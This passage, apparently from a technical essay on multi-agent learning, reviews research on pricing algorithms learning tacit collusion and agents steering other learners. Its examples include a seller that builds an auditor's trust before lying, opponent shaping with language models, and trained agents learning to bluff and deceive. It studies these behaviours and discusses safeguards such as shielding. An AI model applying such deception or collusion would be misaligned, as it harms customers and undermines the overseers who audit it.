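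Stochastic stability is a related idea for learners that keep making occasional mistakes. The stochastically stable outcomes are the ones these learners would play almost all the time in the very long run, as mistakes become extremely rare. Suppose 12 hunters each respond to the mix of choices in the previous round, but with a 1% chance of picking the wrong action. If all of them hunt stag, five simultaneous mistakes leave only seven stag hunters, or 58%, and everyone switches to hare. Switching from hare to stag takes eight simultaneous mistakes. The switch from stag to hare is about 1.6 million times as likely in any round, so in the long run the group almost always hunts hare, which is the stochastically stable outcome.

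Learners may take too long to reach the stochastically stable equilibrium for it to matter. Hunters who start with stag would keep hunting it for 13 million rounds on average, so they would probably still be hunting stag at the end of a training run of one million rounds. When the switch takes this long, a run's starting point predicts its outcome better than stochastic stability does.

A stochastically stable outcome need not be an equilibrium. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) cites Dolgopolov's result that cooperation between Q-learners without memory in the prisoner's dilemma can survive as softmax-type exploration vanishes, but only if they learn fast enough.

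### Pricing programs that learn

Pricing offers the largest body of evidence on which outcome learners choose. Hammond and colleagues studied pricing without simulating learning. They estimated that the home-insurance pricing ban would reduce switching by 14.4 percentage points, weighting the trembling-hand perfect outcomes equally. Even if we accept every outcome they list, the effect could range from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 43.2, depending on which outcomes occur before and after the ban. By contrast, they estimate that the ban leaves the average customer about £29 worse off in every listed outcome, contrary to the regulator's hope.

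Real pricing programs would approach the new equilibrium from the prices they already charge, and they would set prices repeatedly, which adds many equilibria. For example, two firms might each earn 3 per period if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low price. A firm that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 4, and the rival earns 0. If the firms set prices for only one period, the only equilibrium is for both to charge the low price.

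Now suppose each firm charges the high price until someone undercuts, then charges the low price forever. If a firm values next period's profit at δ times this period's, cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Undercutting doesn't pay if δ is at least 1/3. Patient firms can therefore sustain high prices in equilibrium, but charging the low price in every period is still an equilibrium, and game theory alone does not determine which to expect.

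Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learning programs play such a game. Each of two firms had a unit cost of 1 and chose among 15 prices. The competitive price, which is the equilibrium of a single period, was about 1.47, and the price that maximised joint profit was roughly 1.9. Each program received both prices from the previous period and weighted the next period's profit 95% as heavily as current profit. It stored a value for each of the 15 prices after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices, or 3,375 values in total. The programs chose at random at first and explored gradually less. They could not communicate and were not instructed to collude.

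Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting of the learning and exploration parameters. They stopped a session once both programs' preferred actions had stayed the same in every situation for 100,000 periods. Unlike the cycling learners described earlier, the programs met this test in nearly all sessions.

To measure the outcome, they calculated the profit gain

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit)/(joint-maximum profit − competitive profit),

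which is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. It ranged from 70% to 90% across the settings. In the setting that they studied most closely, it averaged 85%, and both programs were playing best responses to each other in about half of the sessions. When they were not, they were usually close. On average, a program was giving up only 0.2% of what a best response would have earned.

The sessions did not converge on a single equilibrium. In 28% of them, both firms settled on the same constant price, and in 37% they settled on different constant prices. In the rest, prices cycled, usually with a period of two. An analyst could predict from these results that prices would be well above the competitive level, but not which prices a given pair of programs would reach.

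### Testing for punishment

The programs may charge high prices because they have learned to collude, or because they have not learned that undercutting is profitable. To distinguish these explanations, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period after learning had finished, then let both programs follow their learned policies.

The other program responded by cutting its own price, typically to about 1.54 if both had been charging 1.78, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then returned gradually to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable overall, costing the program that made them about 3–4% of its discounted profits. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which looks more like punishment than a simple return to a stable price.

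Two other experiments support this interpretation. Without memory, the programs could not punish a price cut, and their profits were only slightly above the competitive level. When they valued the next period's profit at 35% of the current period's, the profit gain fell to 16%. The limited choice of prices could by itself produce a gain of about 12%, so even 16% overstates the effect. Adding competitors weakened collusion but did not eliminate it. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

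Collusion took a long time to learn. At the midpoint of the parameter grid, a session took about 850,000 periods to converge. A firm that changed its price every hour would need 97 years, while one that changed it every minute would need about 19 months. Calvano and colleagues note that prices start rising long before convergence, but they leave open how quickly collusion could realistically be learned.

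An older paper, Stimpson and Goodrich's *Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining?*, found much less cooperation among Q-learners. Each agent divided a resource between a selfish goal and a group goal. The group did best if everyone contributed to the group goal, but each agent always gained by contributing less. Over 10,000 rounds, Q-learners usually ended up contributing nothing, which is the equilibrium of a single round. Letting them remember the previous round made little difference. Training was much shorter than in the pricing experiments, but the game and the exploration rule were also different, so we cannot tell why the results diverged.

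Stimpson and Goodrich also tried a satisficing rule, under which an agent repeats its action if the reward meets its current aspiration and otherwise picks at random. The aspiration starts high and moves slowly towards the rewards the agent receives. Pairs of these agents usually reached full or nearly full cooperation, even though full cooperation is not an equilibrium of the single round. At first almost no combination of actions satisfied both agents, so they kept trying new ones, and full cooperation was often the first combination good enough for both to repeat.

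### High prices without collusion

Chica and colleagues prove that Q-learning firms can also reach high prices because they never find out that undercutting pays. A simplified version, without memory or future profits, uses the two prices from the earlier example. Each firm starts with an estimated value of zero for both prices. Suppose both firms happen to choose the high price first and each earns 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, each firm's estimate for the high price rises to 0.3, while its estimate for the untried low price stays at zero. If both keep choosing the high price until exploration ends, they will charge it forever and never find out that undercutting once would have earned 4.

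The same accident can trap firms at the competitive price, so the sequence of early experiments determines the outcome. Chica and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the probability of locking in high prices by considering only one sequence, in which every firm charges the high price throughout exploration. This proves that firms can lock in high prices, but not that this is common.

Economists call collusion "genuine" if the firms would punish undercutting, and "spurious" if they have failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Customers pay high prices either way, but a rival that explored more thoroughly could profit by undercutting firms whose collusion is spurious. Abada and Lambin (2023), as summarised by Chica and colleagues, attribute seemingly collusive results to imperfect exploration. The deviation test is good evidence against that explanation for most sessions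 in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, because forced undercutting usually lost money. The test does not rule it out for other algorithms or for programs that stop exploring sooner.

Programs may also avoid the trap if they learn what untried prices would have earned. A multiplicative weights learner, for example, would use the payoff of 4 it could have earned by undercutting, and start to favour the low price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes earlier research in which the use of such counterfactual payoffs determined whether prices became competitive. An analyst therefore needs to know what feedback each program receives, even if every program is maximising profit in the same market.

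Simpler software can raise prices too. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies programs that estimate how demand depends on price and then choose the price that looks best. If the estimate uses a mistaken model, prices can settle above the competitive level without any threat of punishment. One possible mistake, which Calvano and colleagues mention, is to leave competitors out of the model. If rivals tend to raise their prices at the same time, a firm loses few customers when it raises its own, and its program may estimate that demand depends little on price.

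### When learners leave the competitive equilibrium

Simulations show what happened under particular settings, while Possnig (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, derives conditions under which learning programs cannot settle on the one-shot equilibrium. His programs use actor-critic learning, in which one component estimates how well actions perform and another adjusts the policy. If the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate, a differential equation approximates how the programs learn. They have a positive probability of reaching the equation's stable resting points and do not converge to its unstable ones.

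Possnig's main example is a market where firms choose how much to produce, and greater total output lowers the price. In the simplest version, if one firm produces 8 units more than at equilibrium, its rival's best response is to produce 4 fewer. The first firm's best response to that is to produce 2 more than at equilibrium, so the disturbance dies away. If the programs set their output based only on the last price, this kind of stability means they can learn the one-shot equilibrium.

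The result can change if the programs track richer information about the past. A small change in output then affects both today's profit and the situation the programs will respond to tomorrow, and hence what they produce. If this effect is strong enough, the one-shot equilibrium becomes unstable. Possnig constructs an example with two situations. In one, the firms hold output down to keep prices high, and in the other they produce a lot to punish each other. Programs started near the one-shot equilibrium moved away from it and towards this collusive arrangement.

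This selection differs from the refinements theorists usually apply. Possnig says he knows of no other selection criterion for repeated games that rules out the one-shot equilibrium even when it is unique. His result also identifies the information the programs use as something a developer or regulator could check, though they would still need to know the market's payoffs to work out which equilibria are stable.

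### Markets outside the laboratory and language models

Field evidence suggests that pricing software can raise prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites research on German towns where two petrol stations competed, which found that margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This fits the idea that the programs reach high prices together. Outsiders rarely see the code, however, so they cannot tell from this evidence whether the programs learned to punish undercutting, failed to explore, or relied on a mistaken model of demand.

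Firms can now also let large language models set prices. These models start with knowledge from their earlier training instead of a table of arbitrary values. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues on whether and how such agents reach high prices without instructions to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports a 2024 finding that profit-seeking language-model firms with lasting memory can divide up markets without communicating, with each firm specialising in certain products and leaving the others to its rival. The earlier training and the prompt could affect which arrangement such agents find, along with anything they learn from their profits.

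Experiments that pair identical agents may overstate how easily real competitors would collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) models firms that differ in patience and predicts that these differences make high prices harder to sustain. In the earlier two-price example, a firm that values next period's profit at 95% of this period's would cooperate, but one that values it at 30% would undercut even though it expects punishment. The paper also studies how such differences affect collusion in a repeated pricing game, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model.

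## Steering another agent through what it learns

An agent that knows its rival is learning can choose its actions to influence what the rival learns. A seller might report honestly for months so that an auditor learns to trust it, and then start lying. An analysis of a single report would not predict the initial honesty, because honesty towards a trusting auditor costs the seller money in that episode and gains it nothing.

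### The same game over many episodes

Because the diagram of the seller and auditor game has no arrow between the two decisions, it contains no path for manipulation.

To draw two episodes, we copy the diagram and give the auditor a policy node in each episode, with an arrow into its decision. The auditor's learning algorithm updates its policy between episodes, so arrows run from the first episode's report, response and payoff into the second policy. This creates a path from the seller's first report, through the auditor's second policy, to the auditor's second decision and the seller's second payoff. The seller has a reason to use this path only if its objective counts that second payoff.

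If the analyst knows the auditor's learning rule, the auditor's policies behave like chance events and the seller faces a single-agent planning problem. The analyst can solve that problem without assuming that the two agents reach equilibrium.

Suppose the auditor always takes the action that would have earned more so far, and the seller sends 800 honest reports followed by 200 lies. Over the honest reports, an auditor that always checked would have lost 400, while one that always trusted would have lost nothing. A trusting auditor then loses 2 on each lie, so the two totals become equal only after the 200th lie. The seller earns 200 from 1,000 reports, or 0.2 per report, compared with 0 at equilibrium, and can then repeat the pattern. Against an auditor using multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1, the seller earns about 0.19 per report. The seller lies in 20% of its reports, as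 at equilibrium, but the lies all come when the auditor has stopped checking.

### What a no-regret learner gives away

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies how much an "optimiser" can earn against a learner whose average regret shrinks to zero. The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is what the optimiser would earn if it publicly committed to a policy and the learner then played a best response, breaking ties in the optimiser's favour. If a seller commits to lying no more than 20% of the time, the auditor is willing to trust every report, so the seller's Stackelberg value is 0.2.

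Deng and colleagues prove that the optimiser can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated (never better than some alternative). If the seller lies 19% of the time, the auditor loses an average of 0.38 per report by trusting and 0.405 by checking. Each check therefore adds 0.025 to the auditor's regret, so a no-regret auditor must eventually almost never check.

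We treated the seller and auditor game as zero-sum, where commitment brings no advantage, by ignoring a part of the seller's utility that depends only on the auditor's action. That part does not affect the seller's best response to a given auditor, but it gives a seller that can influence the auditor a reason to get the auditor to check less.

The optimiser cannot beat the Stackelberg value in the long run if the game is constant-sum or the learner has only two actions. It also cannot do so if the learner has no swap regret, meaning that the learner could not have earned substantially more by replacing every use of one action with another. Without these protections, the optimiser can sometimes do better against mean-based learners, which rarely play an action whose total past payoff is well below the best. Multiplicative weights is one of them. Deng and colleagues give this example, with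 the optimiser's payoff first:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The 0.1 represents a small number that shrinks as the game gets longer. The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimiser plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Mid and the optimiser loses 2. If the optimiser plays Bottom less often, it averages at most 0 however the learner responds.

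Now suppose the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. Over the first half, Left would have earned the learner 50 in total, Right 0 and Mid −500, so the learner has settled on Left. After the switch, Left's total falls below Right's within 50 rounds, while Mid's takes all 500 to catch up. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the optimiser earns 2 in each of them, which averages 0.9 per round over the whole game. With Deng and colleagues' shrinking number, the average approaches 1.

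The learner ends with a total payoff of 0, and playing any single action in every round would not have earned it more, so it has no regret. It does have swap regret, because playing Mid whenever it played Right would have earned it 450 more. A developer who checked only that the learner had no regret would miss the exploitation.

The optimiser in this example knows the learner's payoffs, but in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) it has to discover the Stackelberg policy during play. In one game, the number of rounds this takes grows polynomially with the number of actions against any no-swap-regret learner, but exponentially against some mean-based learners. With more than one learner, the optimiser can also earn less than its Stackelberg value, as a two-learner example in *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows.

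### Misleading one's own agent

People can also steer other agents by giving their own agent a goal that differs from their own. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study users who each enter their preferences into a no-regret learner that then plays for them, as advertisers do when software bids on their behalf. An agent given the user's true preferences can learn to serve them well, but what the user enters also changes how the agent behaves, and therefore what the other agents learn.

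Suppose the seller's owner tells its agent that the fine for a detected lie is 3 when it is really 1. As we saw earlier, a heavier fine leaves the average rate of lying at 20% but reduces checking from 50% to 25%. The owner's real average payoff rises from 0 to 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.1. Exaggerating the fine further brings the payoff closer to 0.2, the Stackelberg value.

In Kolumbus and Nisan's main example, two firms use learning agents to choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms report this cost to their agents, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If one firm reports a cost of 3/8 instead, its agent produces 1/4, the other agent learns to cut back to 1/8, and the misreporting firm's profit rises to 1/32.

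But both users have this incentive. In the equilibrium of the game between them, each reports a cost of 2/5, and each agent produces 1/5. Profits fall to 1/50, while customers benefit because the price falls from 2/3 to 3/5.

A user can gain by misreporting even when they have a dominant action, one that is best whatever the other player does. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, such a user gets 2 by reporting honestly but could get almost 3.5 by overstating one payoff. They also find that users want to misreport their valuations to their agents in second-price auctions, where honest bidding is normally a dominant strategy, but not in first-price auctions, where it is not.

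An analyst who diagrams the game using the goals in the agents' software could therefore correctly predict the agents' average behaviour but misjudge what their owners want. The diagram also needs a decision node for what each owner tells its agent.

### Interfering with a rival's experiments

*Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to corrupt what a rival learns from exploration. In the paper's model, each player repeatedly makes small changes to its own action, such as a price, and observes how its payoff responds. The players vary their actions at different frequencies, so each can separate its own effect on its payoff from everyone else's.

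The deceiver knows the pattern of the victim's changes and adds a scaled copy of it to its own price. Whenever the victim tests a slightly higher price, the deceiver's price rises too, so the victim loses fewer customers than it would have lost by raising its price alone. It concludes that higher prices are more profitable than they are. If the copy is δ times the size of the original, the victim estimates the slope of its payoff as

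∂J_v/∂x_v + δ ∂J_v/∂x_d,

where J_v is the victim's payoff and x_v and x_d are the two players' actions. Only the first term should be there.

For example, suppose two firms have no costs, and each firm's sales equal 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. At the Nash equilibrium, both charge 4 and earn 32. With δ at 1.25, the victim settles at a price of 6 and the deceiver at 4.5. The deceiver's profit rises to 40.5, while the victim's falls to 27. These prices are a Nash equilibrium of a different game, in which the victim's payoff has the slope that it measured. Tang and colleagues call this outcome a "deceptive Nash equilibrium".

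The deceiver can adjust δ gradually until its profit reaches a target, so it does not need to calculate δ in advance. Tang and colleagues find that a deceiver in their two-firm model with equal costs can reach any profit target, however high, though a real rival would run out of customers before the deceiver's profit could rise indefinitely.

Tang and colleagues' proofs assume that the players would converge to a unique Nash equilibrium if nobody interfered. Convergence therefore does not protect the victim, and a settled price does not show that the players have reached the equilibrium of the real game. Keeping the exploration pattern secret would block this attack, and Tang and colleagues compare the pattern to an encryption key. They also identify some payoffs for which the victim is immune. For example, if the deceiver's action does not affect the victim's payoff, the extra term is zero.

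### Opponent shaping

Researchers have also built learning algorithms that take another agent's learning into account, an approach called opponent shaping. The best-known example is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced. An ordinary policy gradient learner, which they call naive, improves its return against the opponent's current policy. A LOLA agent improves the return it expects after the opponent has taken one more learning step. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' policy parameters, V₁ and V₂ for their expected returns, and δ and η for their step sizes. The update is

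θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

Without the last term, this would be ordinary policy gradient. The last term combines how the opponent's policy affects agent 1's return with how agent 1's policy affects the direction in which the opponent learns.

For the seller, this changes the slope from 1 − 2q to 1 − 2q − 5ηp. The new term pushes the seller to lie less, because each lie teaches the auditor to check more, which harms the seller later. If η is 0.1 and the auditor is naive, the point where both agents stop changing has 45% checking instead of 50%, with lying still at 20%. The seller then earns 0.02 per report instead of 0. This is far less than 0.2 because LOLA accounts for only one small learning step by the auditor.

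Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents remember the previous round. Each earns −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. An agent that defects alone earns 0, and the other earns −3. When the agents knew the exact gradients, their average payoffs were as follows:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
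| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Pairs of LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat, in which an agent starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. When a LOLA agent played a naive agent, the naive agent earned less than the LOLA agent but more than it would have against another naive agent, so being steered does not always harm an agent.

LOLA assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return, and notes that LOLA can move agents away from stable fixed points. COLA tries to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent, while SOS blends LOLA with a more stable method, as *LOQA* (2024) explains. LOLA also needs the opponent's parameters or an estimate of them. In a larger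 game where agents cooperate by collecting coins of their own colour, LOLA agents collected their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to those parameters and about 60% when they had to estimate them.

Later methods learn to shape from experience over many episodes. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied this idea to Gemma 2, a language model with about two billion parameters. Each training trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent updated its policy after every episode to increase its return from that episode. The shaper updated only after the whole trial, to increase its total return, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes.

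In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, two naive models ended up in mutual defection, which gives each player 1 per round. Against a naive model, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and the naive model earned 0.10. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, the shaper earned 0.99 and the naive model earned −0.99. Deng and colleagues' results rule out such a large gain against a no-regret learner in a zero-sum game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive model could also have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by always defecting. The naive models therefore had large regret, and a better learning algorithm might have protected them.

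Shaping also helped agents cooperate. In a stag hunt, 90% of the runs with two naive models ended with both hunting hare, whereas runs with a shaper consistently ended with both hunting stag. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, in games with two actions and no conversation, so it is unclear how easily larger models could shape each other by talking. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) studies how agents might cooperate by inferring what their co-players are like during the interaction.

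### Paying another agent to change

An agent could also influence another's learning directly by giving it rewards. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a game in which one agent can earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only if another agent pulls a lever, which loses it 1. A reward of 2 from the first agent would make pulling the lever worthwhile. Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble learning to give this reward, because the recipient may change its behaviour only after many episodes, while the giver's algorithm measures benefits within the same episode.

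Yang and colleagues' agents learn a separate function that decides how much to reward others for each action. After the recipients update their policies, the agents play again, and each agent that gave rewards adjusts this function to increase its own return, minus a penalty for the rewards it gave. Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation in a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma where they have no memory and know the exact gradients.

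Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, warns that the ability to reward other agents also creates a new way to deceive them. An agent that learns from others' rewards may adopt policies that are not in its own interest. He notes that most experiments use identical or very similar agents, so they provide little evidence about agents that give rewards but have goals that conflict with the group's.

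### Which training methods reward steering

Training a seller by policy gradient on the payoff from each report gives it no direct incentive to steer the auditor, because the seller's slope, 1 − 2q, does not depend on how the auditor will behave next. The seller's lies still teach the auditor to check, but this training does not reward the seller for that effect. Far-sighted training does reward an agent for its effect on what another agent learns. The language-model shaper, for example, learned from its total return across several of its opponent's updates. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that giving a naive model extra information about past play was not enough to produce shaping.

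However, short-sighted rewards do not always prevent steering. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change their own future data, as when a news recommender makes its users' interests easier to predict. In one test, an agent plays a kind of prisoner's dilemma against its own past. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should defect, and ordinary policy gradient agents almost always learned to do so.

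The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Agents that cooperated performed better in these comparisons, so the algorithm copied them, even though each agent's own updates still ignored the future. Large populations and frequent comparisons made this more likely.

Q-learning sometimes failed the test without any such selection. In three of five runs, agents that gave no weight to future rewards kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly gets a reward of 0 when it cooperates, because it also cooperated the time before, and −0.5 when it defects, because it also defected the time before. It can therefore estimate that cooperating is at least as good, even though defecting gives 0.5 more reward whatever the previous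 action was.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating agents among copies of the environment, so that one agent's investment benefited another. This largely worked in the simple tests, but not in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training improved accuracy. It also changed users' interests faster and further, but only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The seller could pose a similar risk if a developer trained several versions on single reports and kept whichever earned most over a month, since this could favour versions that build trust and then exploit it.

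A more direct remedy is to remove the path through which an agent influences learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that learns its goals from feedback while acting on them. The paper compares it to a child who asks one parent which career to pursue. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if what it learns depends only on facts about the environment, not on the agent's actions, and they give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. An auditor cannot protect itself this way, because it needs to learn about the seller's behaviour.

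## Deception observed in trained agents

To test an equilibrium prediction about deception, researchers have to calculate a game's equilibrium, train agents in the game, and compare the agents' behavior with the equilibrium. They have mostly done this in very small games, often with only one agent learning.

### A signaller that learned to bluff

Sahbane and colleagues trained an agent in the signaller's game, for which they predicted the equilibrium where every signaller defends. The signaller learned by a minimal form of reinforcement learning, while the target kept its equilibrium policy throughout. Without any safeguard, the signaller learned to defend even when weak, as predicted, and their checking algorithm classed this as deception. They do not say how many times they repeated the training.

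The target never changed, so the signaller only had to find the best response to it. The choice of target also determined which equilibrium the experiment could reach. In the game's other equilibrium, the target attacks only signallers that defend. The best response to that target would have been always to retreat, and a weak signaller would have been honest.

In their second game, the signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a report, and the target bets on the number. The signaller usually gains when the target bets correctly. One time in ten, the signaller gains more if the target bets on the next number up, counting 0 as the number after 2. If the signaller lies only on those occasions, the target still wins 90% of its bets by believing every report. It would win a third by guessing, so it does best to keep believing them. The signaller again learned the deceptive policy.

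Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways of preventing this. The first, path-specific objectives, trains the signaller in a copy of the diagram without the arrow from its action to the target's decision. In the first game, the only reward left is the bonus for the action that suits the signaller's type, so it learns to be honest. In the betting game, the signaller can earn reward only by influencing the target, so it learns nothing useful.

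The second method, shielding, starts from a policy known to be honest. When training finds a policy that earns more reward, the signaller adopts it only if it passes the checking algorithm's test. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games. But it has to check every combination of the random inputs, which may be impractical in a larger game, and developers would have to repeat this whenever the target's policy changed.

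### Hidden roles

In a more complex game, an agent may have to keep up a pretence over many actions. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces Rescue the General, a game inspired by games such as Werewolf and Among Us. In the training version, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes more than one of them. A single red soldier tries to find and kill the general, and a green soldier's only goal is to cut down trees. The soldiers can move and shoot but cannot talk, and only red can see the others' teams. Red scores 10 for killing the general, 5 if time runs out, and −10 if blue succeeds.

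Aitchison and colleagues trained agents in eight runs of 300 million interactions each, using proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy gradient method. In four runs, all the agents learned from the game's rewards alone. In the other four, red also received a reward for misleading other players about its role.

To calculate this extra reward, red estimates how its action a will look to an observer:

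ρ = π_red(a) / [π_red(a)P(red) + π_green(a)P(green) + π_blue(a)P(blue)].

Here π_red(a) is the probability that a red soldier would take this action in the same position, and P(red) is the observer's prior probability that the soldier is red. The terms for green and blue are defined the same way. By Bayes' rule, the observer should multiply P(red) by ρ after seeing the action. The reward is −log ρ, which is positive when the action makes the soldier seem less likely to be red.

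For example, suppose a blue soldier thinks a stranger has a 20% chance of being red, 20% of being green and 60% of being blue. If a red or blue soldier would walk towards a nearby tree 10% of the time and a green one 50%, then ρ is 0.1/0.18, or about 0.56. Walking towards the tree lowers the blue soldier's estimate that the stranger is red from 20% to 11% and earns red a reward of about 0.59 before scaling.

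Aitchison and colleagues recorded this quantity for every soldier, including those that did not receive it as a reward. Red learned to deceive when given the extra reward, but not from the game's rewards alone. Blue soldiers gave each soldier's true role an average probability of 0.71 when red had no extra reward and 0.62 when it did.

Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the deceptive red soldiers left blue worse informed than a naive guess from the team sizes, which would score 0.66. With four runs in each group, the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, about 0.64 to 0.78 and 0.54 to 0.70, overlap and both include 0.66.

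The extra reward had a clearer effect on Red's score, raising its average from −8.71 to −7.21 against opponents drawn from all eight runs. Red still lost most of the time, and the improvement appeared only at the end of training.

Nobody has computed an equilibrium for this game, so we can't say whether red should have learned to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may be worth less to red than they expected, or that an effective deceptive policy may be hard to learn. The higher score favours the second explanation, because it shows that red could have done better against these opponents than it learned to from the game's rewards. But the extra reward changes red's objective, so an equilibrium of the game with this reward might not be an equilibrium of the original game.

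The green soldier unexpectedly became more deceptive during training, although it was not rewarded for deception. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that blue became hostile to green because red was pretending to be green, so green had to hide its own role to survive. They also mention a 2007 experiment in which robots competing for food evolved deceptive signals without a special reward for them. Deception can arise from competition alone, but an agent with an apparent motive to deceive does not always learn to.

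### Messages that cost nothing

In the betting game, a false report does not itself lower the signaller's payoff. Economists call such communication "cheap talk". Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey of experiments on it, explain that the messages do not affect payoffs directly but can link one player's decisions to another's information. The signaller's game is different because a signaller that defends when weak loses its bonus.

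Every cheap talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information. In the betting game, if the signaller reports numbers at random, the target gains nothing by paying attention to them, and if the target ignores the reports, the signaller gains nothing by making them informative. Because the game has this equilibrium as well as one with profitable lies, an analyst who predicts deception has to explain why the agents would not babble.

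Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's model of cheap talk, published in 1982, has many equilibria between babbling and full honesty. A sender sees a state x between 0 and 1 and sends a message, and a receiver then chooses a number y. The receiver wants y to equal x, but the sender wants it to equal x + b, where b is the sender's bias. Their utilities are

Receiver: −(y − x)²

Sender: −(y − x − b)².

Suppose all states from 0 to 1 are equally likely and the bias is 0.1. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would add 0.1 to every one, so full honesty is not an equilibrium. But the sender can credibly use two vague messages, "low" for states below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The receiver responds with the average state in each group, 0.15 or 0.65. When the state is 0.3, the sender wants the receiver to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so the sender prefers to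 say "low" for states below 0.3 and "high" for states above it.

This is the most informative equilibrium at that bias. The receiver's average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 under babbling. The best equilibrium becomes less informative as the bias grows, and only babbling remains once the bias is large enough.

### Two learners that develop a language

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two Q-learners play a version of this game with six evenly spaced states. The sender chose among six messages and the receiver among 11 numbers. Neither remembered earlier rounds, and the messages had no meaning at the start. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias from 0 to 0.5.

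At most levels of bias, the learners converged almost exactly to a Nash equilibrium. The exceptions were near the bias levels where full honesty stops being an equilibrium and where babbling becomes the only one. Even there, neither agent could have gained more than about 0.00085 on average by switching to a best response, which is less than 1% of the receiver's gain from learning the state exactly instead of hearing nothing.

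Condorelli and Furlan measured how informative the messages were using normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the message reveals nothing about the state and 1 if it identifies the state. The learners communicated substantially whenever an informative equilibrium existed, and less as the bias rose. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached the most or second most informative equilibrium. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium.

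The match was worse at low biases. Full honesty is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, because the states are 0.2 apart and overstating by one step would overshoot the number the sender wants. But the learners were fully honest only when the bias was nearly zero. At a bias of about 0.05, they had already moved to the equilibrium that is best for biases just above 0.1. An analyst who expected the best equilibrium would have overestimated the sender's honesty. Longer exploration brought the learners closer to the best equilibrium.

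In these equilibria, the receiver gets vague information but interprets it correctly. The result looks more like manipulation in one variant of the game, where low states were more common than high ones. There, the sender earned more than under babbling, but the receiver earned less. A receiver at equilibrium cannot do worse than under babbling, because it could ignore every message. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation, but suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good responses.

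### A language that keeps changing

The outcome is different when the receiver always knows the sender's current policy and responds optimally to it. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) study this case in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, again with a Q-learning sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. They have in mind a platform that sends price advice to a large population of users, none of whom can influence its learning alone.

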